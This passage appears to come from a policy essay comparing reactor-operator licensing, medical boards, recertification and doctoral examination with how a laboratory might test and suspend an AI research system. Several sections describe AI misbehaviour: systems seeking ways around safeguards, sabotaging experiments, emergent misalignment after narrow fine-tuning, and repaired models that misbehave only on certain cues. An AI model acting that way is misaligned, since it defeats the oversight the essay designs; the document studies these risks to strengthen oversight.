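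The NRC's rules are much lighter for a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". To qualify under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, a plant must meet its safety limits without any human action. Its safety features must also keep working if someone makes a credible mistake, either by doing the wrong thing or by failing to act. A reactor that cools itself after every accident the designers analyzed would still fail if an operator could easily switch off the cooling by mistake.

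eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* automatically licenses anyone who is employed to work the controls at such a plant and follows the rules, so operators don't apply to the NRC for a license. The NRC can suspend an individual's license. The plant must still train and test its operators under NRC-approved programs and remove those who fail, but it can propose how often to retest its operators. The plant sends the NRC a list of their names once a year.

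Other recent changes affect operators less. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) put an expiry date on one section of the existing operator rules, but that section concerns who may issue binding legal interpretations. According to Power Magazine's list of affected regulations, a large package of reforms the NRC proposed in July 2026 would amend Part 53 but not the existing operator rules.

In terms of Mayer and colleagues' model, the NRC accepts less evidence of trustworthiness (T) under Part 53 because the plant's design has reduced the risk (R). This is sensible if the design works as promised, although the rules are too new to have a track record. The NRC's design review also becomes more important, because an error there would weaken both the physical protection and the case for lighter testing.

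A laboratory could apply the same reasoning to an AI researcher. It would need less evidence of skill from a system that runs small experiments on isolated computers, where people can discard the results, than from one that can change the company's main models. However, the Part 53 test concerns credible mistakes, and the NRC has separate security rules for people who might do deliberate harm. An AI system might look for ways around its safeguards, so the laboratory would also need skilled people to try to break them. Isolation also can't contain a flawed result once the laboratory uses it to train the next model.

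## Medical boards: how often and how quickly licenses are withdrawn

Reactor operators must pass a test every year to stay at the controls, but American doctors take no comparable test to keep a medical license. State medical boards, which license doctors, renew the license every few years for a fee and, in most states, proof of continuing education. A board therefore usually learns that a doctor has become dangerous only when someone tells it.

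### From complaint to sanction

Procedures differ between states, but most cases follow much the same path:

1. A patient, relative, colleague, hospital or insurer complains. Staff close complaints that the board has no power over.
2. An investigator collects medical records and asks the doctor to respond. If the complaint is about the quality of care, a doctor in the same specialty usually reviews it.
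3. Board members close the case, offer a settlement or file formal charges. Many cases end in a settlement.
4. If the doctor contests the charges, there is a hearing with lawyers and witnesses. The board then makes the final decision, which the doctor can appeal in court.

The standard of proof also depends on the state. Some states require a "preponderance of the evidence", which means the board must find that the misconduct more likely happened than not. Others require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard that is harder to meet when, for example, a patient describes an assault that nobody else saw. New Hampshire's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to replace the lower standard with the higher one.

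| Sanction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reprimand | Public criticism; the doctor keeps practicing |
| Probation | The doctor keeps practicing under conditions, such as having a chaperone present |
| Restriction | The doctor may not do certain work, such as prescribing opioids |
| Suspension | The doctor may not practice for a set time or until meeting certain conditions |
| Summary suspension | The doctor must stop at once, before a full hearing |
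| Voluntary surrender | The doctor gives up the license, often to end an investigation |
| Revocation | The doctor loses the license, though some later apply to get it back |

Summary suspension resembles the FAA's emergency orders against pilots. Boards generally reserve it for doctors who seem to be an immediate danger to patients.

The Texas Medical Board (2025) disciplined 13 doctors at its December meeting. Four of the orders concerned the standard of care, and three followed peer review or action by other states. One doctor surrendered a license.

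### How often boards act

In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Oshel and Steinbrook count the sanctions that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practice. They leave out reprimands and probation, because they consider most probation conditions unenforceable. Their figures come from the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database to which boards, hospitals and malpractice insurers must report.

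| Year | Serious actions, all boards |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,489 |
| 2018 | 1,391 |
| 2019 | 1,493 |
| 2020 | 1,235 |
| 2021 | 1,289 |
| 2022 | 1,250 |
| 2023 | 1,196 |

From 2021 to 2023, boards took serious action against about one license in 1,200 each year. The pandemic may explain the sudden drop in 2020, but it is a weaker explanation for 2023, when the total was even lower.

Oshel and Steinbrook wrote the ranking for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants boards to be stricter. Among the 54 boards with at least 5,000 licensed doctors, Ohio came first with 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, nearly eleven times the rate of neighboring Indiana, which came last with 0.17. Teegardin (2026) reports in *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* that Alaska ranks first in Public Citizen's latest ranking, which covers 2023 to 2025, followed by Ohio and Alabama.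 Indiana is still last and Georgia is next to last. Georgia averaged 13.3 serious actions a year and would need about six times as many to match Alaska's rate.

Judging boards by these rates is risky. Alaska ranked fifteenth in 2021–2023 with five actions a year, and six more a year would have put it first. Boards also punish doctors for misconduct that another state has already dealt with, so one dangerous doctor with several licenses can raise several states' rates. Conversely, a state where many license holders live and work elsewhere will look lenient. Probation doesn't count toward a board's rate, even where the conditions work. Nobody knows what the right rate is. Oshel and Steinbrook acknowledge that even the 2.29 per 1,000 that Kentucky reached in 2017–2019 may not be enough to protect patients.

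These objections cast doubt on the ranking of the boards in the middle of the table, but they can't easily explain the gap between Ohio and Indiana. At Ohio's rate, Indiana would have taken about 175 serious actions over the three years, but it took 16. Pennsylvania's main board took 84 serious actions in 2017 and none in 2023. The state's doctors can't have improved that much in six years, so the board must have changed how it worked.

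### Doctors with a record

A fairer test of a board is what it does about doctors whom others have already identified as a problem. Malpractice payments are one possible sign of such a doctor. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (Studdert et al., 2016) used the data bank to study 66,426 claims paid between 2005 and 2014. About 1 percent of all doctors accounted for 32 percent of the claims. Doctors with three paid claims were about three times as likely to have another as doctors with one, and had a 24 percent chance of another within two years.

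Malpractice payments are an imperfect measure of bad care. Insurers sometimes settle weak claims to save legal costs, and brain surgeons get sued more often than psychiatrists. But a long series of payments should at least make a board look more closely at the doctor. Oshel and Steinbrook report that by the end of 2023, 9,837 doctors had at least five payments on record since 1990. Boards had never taken licensing action against 75 percent of them.

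Hospital discipline is a stronger signal because it comes from colleagues who know the doctor's work. A hospital grants each doctor privileges (permission to treat patients there) and can restrict or withdraw them. Hospitals and similar organizations had reported 17,054 doctors for actions that limited their privileges for more than 30 days. Boards had ever acted against the licenses of only 51.8 percent of these doctors, even counting reprimands. Among the 933 doctors whose peers had judged them an immediate threat to health or safety, the figure was 54.1 percent, so boards had taken no action against about 430 of them. Some may have retired, or a board may have looked into the case and disagreed, but these reasons are unlikely to explain all 430 or so cases.

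Even when a board does act, the doctor may reoffend. In *Sanctions and Recidivism*, Grant and Alfred (2007) found that doctors whom boards had sanctioned in the 1990s were much more likely than other doctors to be sanctioned a few years later. Boards probably watch sanctioned doctors more closely, which would explain part of the difference, but the result is still poor for sanctions that were meant to reform doctors.

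### Warning signs in medical school

Some of these doctors had been criticized before they were licensed. For *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School* (2005), Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues studied 235 graduates of three medical schools whom state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003. They matched each with two graduates of the same school and about the same year who had no disciplinary record. Researchers who did not know which group a doctor belonged to then searched the student files for signs of unprofessional behavior, such as missing clinics or arguing when criticized.

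Unprofessional behavior appeared in the files of 39 percent of the disciplined doctors and 19 percent of the others. After adjustment for grades, test scores, sex and specialty, it tripled the odds of later discipline. Low grades in the first two years and low admission test scores also predicted discipline, but less strongly. The strongest predictor was severe irresponsibility, which raised the odds by a factor of 8.5. But only 24 students in the study showed it, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.8 to 40.1.

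The result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that training ratings for professionalism predicted how patients experienced a doctor. Carelessness toward duties seems to persist for years in people who aren't hiding it. The study provides less evidence about skill, because unprofessional behavior accounted for at least 74 percent of the violations and incompetence or ill health for only 6 percent.

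A school could not use these signs to decide whom to expel. Suppose that boards eventually discipline 2 percent of graduates. If unprofessional behavior is as common in each group as Papadakis and colleagues found, the share of students with such behavior who are later disciplined is

(0.02 × 0.39) / (0.02 × 0.39 + 0.98 × 0.19) ≈ 0.04.

About 96 percent of the students with a bad mark in their file would never face discipline, and the school would still miss most of the students who were later disciplined. The marks would be more useful as a reason to supervise someone closely during residency, where extra attention does little harm if the concern is mistaken.

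### Colleagues and hospitals that do not report

Once a doctor is in practice, colleagues are often the first to notice a problem. DesRoches and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,891 American doctors for *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*. Only 64 percent completely agreed that doctors should report colleagues who are significantly impaired or incompetent. Seventeen percent had direct personal knowledge of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice, and a third of those doctors had not reported the colleague. Their most common reason was that they believed someone else was dealing with the problem. Others thought that nothing would come of a report, or feared retaliation. The true share who did not report may be higher, since doctors may be reluctant to admit that they failed in a professional duty.

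The law requires hospitals to report to the data bank when they limit a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days, or when a doctor resigns while under investigation. Oshel and Steinbrook describe hospitals that avoid reporting by arranging for the doctor to resign just before an investigation opens or just after it closes. Malpractice payments can also go unreported, for example if the patient never asks for money in writing.

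Boards often don't look at the reports that do exist. Hospitals must check the data bank when they appoint a doctor and every two years after that, but federal law doesn't require boards to check it. A board can pay $2.50 per doctor per year to receive new reports within 24 hours. Thirty-two boards had enrolled no doctors in this service in 2023. Enrolling all of Georgia's roughly 55,000 doctors would cost about $137,500 a year.

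Oshel and Steinbrook suggest that enrollment goes with stricter discipline, because nearly all the boards that enrolled most of their doctors rank in the top twenty. But their own table contradicts this, ranking Massachusetts 38th and Florida's osteopathic board 28th, although both enrolled nearly all their doctors. Access to the reports is cheap and sensible, but a board also has to act on them.

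### Christopher Duntsch

Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon, operated on more than 30 patients in the Dallas area between 2011 and 2013. He injured most of them, and two died. Laura Beil's *A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (ProPublica, 2018) follows him through the institutions that could have stopped him.

Duntsch trained at the University of Tennessee in Memphis and spent much of that time on laboratory research. Prosecutors later concluded that he had taken part in fewer than 100 operations by the end of his training, while a typical neurosurgery resident does about 1,000. During his residency, the university sent him to a program for impaired doctors because of suspected cocaine use, then let him finish. The residency program could have held him back until he had operated more, but his supervisors recommended him to employers, who had little other evidence of his ability because he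 had never practiced independently.

In February 2012, at Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano, Duntsch operated on the neck of his friend Jerry Summers, who woke up unable to move his arms or legs. The hospital stopped Duntsch from operating for a few weeks and then let him return. In March, Kellie Martin bled to death after he performed a routine operation on her back. Baylor let him resign in April, with a letter that mentioned no outstanding concerns. It did not report him to the data bank and, according to Beil, did not have to, because his leave had lasted less than 31 days and his resignation counted as voluntary. His departure had already protected the hospital's own patients, and a report might have provoked him to sue.

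Dallas Medical Center gave him temporary privileges that July, before it had finished checking his background. Within days, Floella Brown suffered a fatal stroke after he operated on her neck, and Mary Efurd came out of back surgery barely able to move her legs. This hospital also ended his privileges without reporting him to the data bank.

Robert Henderson, the surgeon who tried to repair Efurd's spine, found hardware in her muscle instead of on the bone, and a severed nerve root. He wondered whether Duntsch was an impostor and sent a photograph to the University of Tennessee to check. He also complained to the Texas Medical Board. Meanwhile, Duntsch found other places to operate and injured more patients. The board suspended Duntsch's license in June 2013, about 11 months after Henderson's complaint, and revoked it that December. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring Efurd, and he received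 a life sentence.

The board's chairman at the time later explained that investigators had needed to establish a pattern of patient injury before they could suspend him. By the end of July 2012, two patients had died and two had been left severely disabled, within six months and at two hospitals. These cases formed a pattern, but no one had put the records together. As with the Colgan captain, each institution had seen only part of the pattern and was free to do nothing more once he left.

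### The boards' defense

Duntsch is an extreme case, and he is easier to recognize in hindsight than among thousands of complaints. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* records 3,938 cases opened that year, of which 1,545 mainly concerned substandard care unrelated to prescribing. Good surgeons can have terrible outcomes, especially if they accept the riskiest cases. Suspending a doctor takes away a livelihood and leaves patients without their doctor, so a board should hear the doctor's side before making a suspension permanent.

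Boards can also abuse their powers. The Arizona Auditor General's *Arizona Medical Board Performance Audit and Sunset Review* (2026) criticizes the state's board for unauthorized disciplinary actions and slowness. According to the review's highlights, 78 percent of the complaints the board closed had taken more than 180 days, although the board generally issued licenses on time. The Arizona Medical Board (2026) accepted the finding on delays. Slow investigations also hurt doctors who have done nothing wrong, as the Arizona Medical Association's *Arizona Auditor General Finds Delays in Medical Board Complaint Process* (2026) implies by raising concerns on both sides of the process.

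Boards blame much of the delay on a lack of money. In North Carolina, the number of investigations opened each year has risen by more than 70 percent since 2020, according to the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 NC Medical Board Annual Report* (2026). Georgia diverts a significant part of doctors' license fees to other state spending, and its board plans to ask for 25 new positions to work through a backlog. Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton (2026), in *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors*, report that lawmakers largely ignored a state audit's advice to strengthen the board's funding. The lack of funding is a good defense of the board's staff, but it doesn't help patients. Boards can also reasonably blame delays on reports they never received, unless they fail to read reports that are available to them.

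Lack of money does not explain every delay, since a medical board needs very little staff time to publish charges it has already written. *An OB-GYN Was Repeatedly Accused of Sexual Misconduct* (Hiruko, 2026) describes a Washington State doctor whom a patient first accused in January 2022. Two more complaints followed in 2023 and a fourth in 2024, but the state's medical board did not file charges until April 2025. *Washington Law Says to Alert the Public When Doctors Are Accused* (Hiruko, 2026) reports that the board then took six weeks to announce the charges. The doctor kept seeing patients, and one alleges that he abused her in those weeks. At least 84 patients have since filed lawsuits about his care. In 12 other cases, the board told the public about the charges only after the case had ended, and the doctors kept their licenses in the meantime.

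Due process is also a weaker argument against a short suspension than against revocation. Suppose that a dangerous doctor does harm *H* for each month in practice, and that suspending a safe doctor does harm *C* for each month, to the doctor and to patients who have to go elsewhere. If *p* is the probability that the doctor is dangerous, a temporary suspension does more good than harm when

*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*).

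If withdrawing a safe doctor's license would do as much harm as leaving a dangerous doctor in practice, the board should act when the doctor is more likely dangerous than not, as under the preponderance standard. If leaving the dangerous doctor in practice would do nine times as much harm, a 10 percent probability is enough. When a surgeon's patients keep dying or losing the use of their limbs, waiting for near certainty gives far too little weight to the risk to future patients.

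### Stopping an AI researcher in time

The harm a dangerous doctor does before losing a license depends on how quickly the doctor harms patients and how long it takes for someone to notice the problem, someone to report it, and the board to decide. Henderson noticed and reported the problem within days, but the board still took 11 months to decide.

An AI researcher could do damage much faster than a doctor. Redwood Research suggests that a system could work 30 times as fast as a person. At that speed, each copy could do about 15 years of human work within Arizona's 180-day target. A laboratory should therefore decide in advance what evidence will trigger a suspension, and suspend the system before carrying out a full investigation.

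This is easier to justify than suspending a doctor, because the system has no career to lose and the laboratory can restart it if the suspicion was wrong. But the laboratory may lose money or fall behind a competitor while the system is idle, so it will be tempted to explain away the evidence. Like Baylor, it will also be tempted to fix the problem without telling anyone. A duty to report suspensions to an outside body should therefore cover even short suspensions and models that the laboratory withdraws voluntarily.

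Reporting could also fail inside the laboratory. Doctors who know of an incompetent colleague often assume someone else is handling it, and engineers who see a system misbehave may assume the same. AI systems that monitor one another may share the flaw they are supposed to report, particularly if they are copies of one model.

Suspension also comes too late for work that people already rely on. Once a laboratory has used a flawed result to train another model, it has to find and suspend that model as well.

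## Keeping and regaining certification, and re-testing AI systems after changes

Medical boards learn of most failing doctors through complaints, so they can easily miss a doctor whose knowledge is slowly going out of date. In the United States, private specialty boards try to fill this gap.

A state license covers the whole of medicine, so a psychiatrist could legally set a broken leg. Board certification is narrower and voluntary. A specialty board awards it to doctors who have trained in the specialty and passed the board's exam. Many hospitals and insurers require it, so a doctor who loses certification may lose work while keeping the license.

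### From lifetime certificates to continuous questions

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) gave its first exam in 1936, and for half a century it issued certificates that lasted for life. According to ABIM's *Exam Administration History*, every certificate the board issued after 1990 expires after ten years. Doctors who already held lifetime certificates kept them.

In 2000 the member boards of the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) introduced Maintenance of Certification (MOC), which kept the periodic exam and added requirements on professional conduct and quality improvement (ABMS, 2024). Some of these additions were hard to run. CancerNetwork's *What Do American Board of Internal Medicine Recertification Exams Measure?* reports that ABIM at first required doctors to assess their own practice and plan improvements, but dropped the requirement because of difficulties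 with the methods.

In 2022 ABIM introduced the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as an alternative to the ten-year exam. Doctors who choose it answer 30 questions every quarter on their own computers, and ABIM decides after five years whether they have passed. The assessment covers 17 specialties, and doctors may look up the answers, according to ABIM's *News and Notes*. In the assessment's first two years, doctors used it to maintain more than 51,300 certificates and the older exam to maintain about 13,600, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM*.

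ABIM counted 93,732 of 94,672 certificates (99 percent) as meeting the requirement for 2025. That isn't a pass rate, because nobody using the continuous assessment had yet reached the five-year decision. Most doctors probably met the requirement just by answering enough questions.

Continuous questions can reveal a decline sooner than an exam every ten years, and doctors can't prepare for them with one burst of study. They also let doctors look things up, as they do in normal practice. But the link that Gray and colleagues found between exam scores and early deaths concerns the initial certification exam, where doctors can't look things up. ABIM still has to show that scores on the open-book questions also predict patients' outcomes.

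### Whether recertification improves care

The switch to ten-year certificates allows a fairly clean comparison, because doctors who certified just before and just after it had similar training but only the later group had to recertify. Gray and colleagues (2014) used Medicare records to compare the patients of 956 internists who certified in 1991 with those of 974 who certified in 1989. Hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented rose at about the same rate in both groups. Costs grew about 2.5 percent less among patients of the doctors who had to recertify.

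Hayes and colleagues (2014) compared 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifetime ones at four veterans' hospitals. They found no significant difference on any of ten measures of care, such as blood pressure control. With only 105 doctors, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The Medicare study is stronger evidence, and it suggests that the requirement kept few patients, if any, out of the hospital.

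Exams look more useful as a way to find weak doctors. McDonald and colleagues (2018), a team at ABIM, found that internists who had not passed the recertification exam within ten years were about twice as likely to face state discipline as those who had. Some of those who had not passed may never have taken the exam, and a doctor who ignores a deadline may be careless in other ways too. The link could still help a hospital decide which doctors to watch, but it doesn't show that studying for the exam makes doctors safer.

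There is better evidence that doctors need some kind of repeated check. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies of experience and quality of care. In about half, doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome measured, and very few studies found that they did better. Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) studied older patients treated by hospital doctors. After adjustment, 10.8 percent died within 30 days if the doctor was under 40, and 12.1 percent if the doctor was 60 or over. Some of this gap may reflect how an earlier generation trained. But age made no difference among doctors with many patients, which suggests that steady practice helps preserve skill.

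Critics object to the cost of recertification and question the evidence for it. Buscemi, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, found no strong evidence that recertified internists have better patient outcomes, and noted that few internists with lifetime certificates had volunteered to recertify. The essay *Maintenance of Certification* argues that doctors should certify once and then direct their own learning. It cites a board-sponsored analysis from 2002, which found that fewer than 5 percent of studies on the value of certification used suitable methods.

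Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi (2015) estimated that MOC would cost an internist about $23,600 over ten years, mostly in time, though ABIM has since relaxed some of the rules behind that estimate. Fisher and Schloss (2016), in *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, report that ABIM moved about $76 million from testing fees to its own foundation between 1989 and 2007. A board that earns money from a requirement isn't the best judge of whether doctors need it, though the transfers aren't evidence about whether the exam works.

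ABIM answers that MOC reassures the public that doctors are keeping up (Bendix 2024, *The MOC Learning Knowledge Assessment*). It can also point out that 70 percent of its certified doctors consider the new assessment fair. But reassurance is worth having only if the test identifies doctors who have fallen behind. The studies of discipline and early deaths suggest that ABIM's exams identify some of them. This is a decent argument for testing knowledge, but it doesn't justify the rest of the program.

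### Returning after years away

A doctor can stop seeing patients for years, to raise children or run a hospital, and keep a valid license throughout. State boards therefore need a rule for when such a doctor must prove competence again. They usually require it after more than two years away from patient care, according to *Reentry to Practice* (2025), a policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). The two-year threshold is based on the boards' experience and experts' judgment, and the FSMB acknowledges that there is little research on re-entry. It wants boards to consider each case individually, including what the doctor did while away and whether she plans to perform procedures.

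States differ in how much a returning doctor has to prove. Under the Alabama Administrative Code's *Reentry To Practice Rule*, an absence of over two years creates a "rebuttable presumption of clinical incompetence", so the doctor has to prove competence. The North Carolina Medical Board's *MD DO Reentry Process* describes three paths. The default is the strictest and requires a full assessment of competence followed by a monitored return. Doctors with clean records who left for family or academic reasons can take a lighter path.

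A full re-entry under the FSMB's policy works roughly like this:

1. The doctor describes the work she intends to do, including the setting and types of patients.
2. An assessment program or a supervisor tests her knowledge and skills.
3. She and the board agree on a plan to fill the gaps.
4. She sees patients under a supervisor whom the board has approved. Ideally, this is a certified doctor in the same field with five years of continuous practice and no recent discipline. In Massachusetts, the supervisor reports to the board every month.
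5. She shows the board that she has completed the plan.

The FSMB distinguishes re-entry from retraining. An obstetrician-gynecologist who returns to delivering babies may need re-entry, but one who wants to become a family doctor needs retraining, probably including a new residency. One who gives up obstetrics to practice only gynecology doesn't necessarily need retraining, because she is narrowing her scope of practice.

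*Physicians Reentering Clinical Practice* (2011) reports on 62 doctors whom a nonprofit assessment center tested using simulated patients, interviews with specialists and other exercises. All had left practice voluntarily, without disciplinary action, and wanted to return to their old field. They had been away for 8.1 years on average.

| Result | Doctors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to practice independently | 15 | 24.2% |
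| Moderate educational needs | 22 | 35.5% |
| More extensive needs, with supervision at first | 21 | 33.9% |
| Needed residency training | 4 | 6.5% |

About three-quarters therefore needed some education, but few had to start again. Older doctors and those who had been away longer did worse, but the study can't separate the two effects because older doctors also tended to have been away longer. Having an active license made no significant difference to the results, so boards shouldn't treat an active license as evidence of current skill.

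The study is weaker support for the two-year rule. Most of the doctors had been away far longer than two years, and the center didn't test a comparison group of similar doctors who had never left, some of whom might also have needed education. The center also provides the kind of education it recommends. Still, the study cites research showing that doctors judge their own gaps poorly, especially when the gaps are large, which is a problem for critics of MOC who want doctors to decide for themselves what to study.

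Retraining can be short. Of the 12 doctors who entered a retraining program in New Mexico between 2004 and 2014, 11 completed it, in a median of four weeks, and received full licenses. The program had turned away applicants who needed more training. Nobody knows whether such programs make patients safer, partly because boards rarely follow up. In the FSMB's survey, 69 percent of the boards that responded did not collect data on how many people left practice and applied to return.

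### Planned changes to medical AI

A doctor who returns to practice after five years may have lost some skill, but she is still the same person. An AI system can change much more while keeping its name. Its developer can train a new model with new weights, or fine-tune the existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. It can also leave the weights alone and give the system new instructions, new tools or a memory of earlier work.

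American law already covers AI medical devices that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to authorize a significant change to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the new version. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer can skip this step if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorized.

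The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the version reissued in August 2025 keeps them. The first part lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second describes how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third weighs the benefits and risks. The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data.

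One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original version. If the new version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again.

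In another version of the example, the manufacturer discovers that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins. The software performs its original task as well as before, but the manufacturer needs new authorization to offer the prediction feature because the plan contained no tests for it. A manufacturer would also need new authorization if it made a planned change without following the agreed testing method.

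Comparing each update with the original prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose an update is allowed to reduce accuracy by up to 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before, accuracy could fall by 20 points over ten updates without a failed test. If it compares every version with the original, the total loss can't exceed 2 points.

The main weakness is that manufacturers run the tests themselves, and the FDA doesn't intend to review again whether changes made under a plan were adequate. This may be acceptable for software that does one job and whose errors can be measured. The FDA recommends that plans cover only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, but a general-purpose AI researcher could go wrong in too many ways to fit on a short list.

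### Narrow training with broad effects

It can be hard to predict what a change to an AI system will affect. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model misbehaves broadly after training on a narrow task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues first found this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

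*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from incorrect training data in many other domains. It also occurred in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

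Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which a single rank-1 adapter, a tiny add-on to a model's weights, was enough to produce emergent misalignment. The content of the training matters more than the size of the change. When they fine-tuned models on the same questions with good answers in place of bad ones, the models showed almost no emergent misalignment. However, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which training on ordinary, harmless examples made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

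Most of these experiments used data that researchers chose because it causes trouble, so they don't show how often routine fine-tuning goes wrong. A laboratory wouldn't deliberately train its AI researcher on bad answers, but it may not know that its training is flawed. Domingues and colleagues also cite research in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks, including in the kind of training that companies use for real products.

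Finding the damage requires a wide range of tests. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehavior is uneven across questions. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, fine-tuned on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same overall score could misbehave in different ways, so a laboratory that checked only for dangerous advice could miss a model that had become deceptive.

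The number of questions matters too. If a changed model misbehaves on a share *m* of the relevant questions, the chance that *n* independent questions all miss the problem is

(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the problem appeared in 40.7 percent of answers, a spot check of six questions would miss it only about 4 percent of the time. If it appeared in 1 percent, the check would need about 300 questions to reduce the chance of a miss to 5 percent. An AI researcher that sabotaged one experiment in a hundred could do serious harm, so a spot check needs hundreds of questions of each important kind.

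Repairs need testing as well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of good data can reverse the effect. The reversal was less complete in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), where the misalignment score of one example answer fell from 95 to 55. Domingues and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a repaired model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues, a fault that no number of standard questions would reveal.

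Looking inside the model might help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies an internal "toxic persona" pattern that distinguishes misaligned models from aligned ones. In some cases, this pattern revealed misalignment before the ordinary tests did.

### A graded rule for AI researchers

These findings support a rule based on what has changed. The table combines the doctors' re-entry process with the FDA's fixed pass marks.

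| Change | Test before the system resumes work | Earlier permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions or new notes in memory | Spot check on new examples of its usual tasks and on safety questions from unrelated areas | Continues if the system passes |
| A new tool, or access to new data or computers | Spot check, plus tests of what the new access makes possible | Continues for old tasks; new tasks start under direct supervision |
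| Any change to the weights, including light fine-tuning | Full re-entry: all skill and safety tests, then a supervised period | Ends |

Changes to the weights belong in the strictest category because nobody can yet tell from the size or purpose of a training run how widely it will affect behavior. The laboratory should have to justify a lighter test, as returning doctors do in North Carolina. It could agree on the tests in advance, as under an FDA plan, but even with such a plan, permission for the old weights shouldn't carry over to the new ones.

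If new instructions give an AI system a different job, the laboratory should treat this like a change of medical specialty and test the system for that job. The system's memory can also grow every day without anyone deciding to change the system, so the laboratory should run spot checks at fixed intervals as well as after deliberate changes. It should compare each result with that of the last version that passed full re-entry, and require full re-entry again if the system fails a spot check.

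Laboratories update their models often, which makes it hard to supervise each new version before it works independently. Automated tests can run on many computers at once, but a supervised period takes time. If new weights arrived every six weeks and supervision lasted four, each version would work independently for only two weeks before the next one arrived. Unlike a hospital, a laboratory can keep the old version working under its existing permission until the new one receives its own, and go back to the old version if the new one fails.

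## When a researcher is judged ready to work independently

Nobody retests scientists after they earn a doctorate, whereas a physician who returns to practice after years away may have to prove her competence again. In most fields, people may do research without a doctorate. Scientists become independent by passing a few assessments early in their careers and then persuading others to give them jobs and funding. Of all the human systems for granting independence, this one is closest to alignment research, because its examiners also judge work whose value may stay unclear for years.

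### From student to independent scientist

Details vary between universities, but an American scientist usually goes through these stages:

| Stage | What it should show | What the judges see |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying exam | The student knows enough to begin research | Answers to questions |
| Thesis proposal | She can plan a project worth doing | A written plan |
| Committee meetings | The project is on course | Summaries of results |
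| Thesis defense | She can do independent research | The finished thesis and her answers about it |
| Postdoctoral work | She can keep producing results in a senior scientist's laboratory | Papers and reference letters |
| Independent grant | She can choose problems and lead a group | An application and a list of publications |

*British PhD assessment* (Morley, Leonard and David, 2013) describes the British defense as a private oral exam, called a viva, usually with two examiners, at least one of them from another university. Most Australian universities hold no oral exam and send the thesis to two or three outside examiners.

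The judges at these stages do not normally watch the research being done. An adviser sees more than the committee, but may still see mostly graphs and drafts. On the medical scale, many doctoral students work at level 3 almost from the start, alone at the bench with help nearby. Universities can allow this because a student's failed experiment usually wastes only time and materials, while a resident's mistake can kill a patient.

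### How examiners judge a thesis

For *'It's a PhD, not a Nobel Prize'*, Mullins and Kiley (2002) interviewed 30 experienced examiners at Australian universities. Most spent the equivalent of three or four full days on a thesis. They usually formed an impression by the end of the second or third chapter. A good impression made them read the rest more sympathetically, though some later changed their minds.

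The examiners couldn't watch the research, so they looked for indirect signs of its quality. They took typing errors and wrong references as a warning that the experiments might be careless too. Half of them gave students credit for having published in a reputable journal, and one said that after two or three good papers "you can put your feet up". Some expected a good thesis because they knew the supervisor. These signs are reasonable, but they overlap, because the journal's reviewers also saw only finished work and may have trusted the same supervisor.

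Tidy writing is becoming a less reliable sign of careful research. Inside Higher Ed's *The Post-Human Dissertation* reports that many faculty members at dissertation defenses now wonder how much of the work AI produced. An AI researcher's reports will nearly always look tidy, so reviewers should give no credit for tidiness.

In a group of 30 experienced examiners, only a third took the university's own criteria into account. *Examining the examiners* (Kiley and Mullins, 2004) found that newer examiners rely more on written criteria and on memories of their own doctorates. Experienced examiners expect a thesis to pass and consider newcomers too harsh. The 30 had examined more than 300 theses and reported only ten failures.

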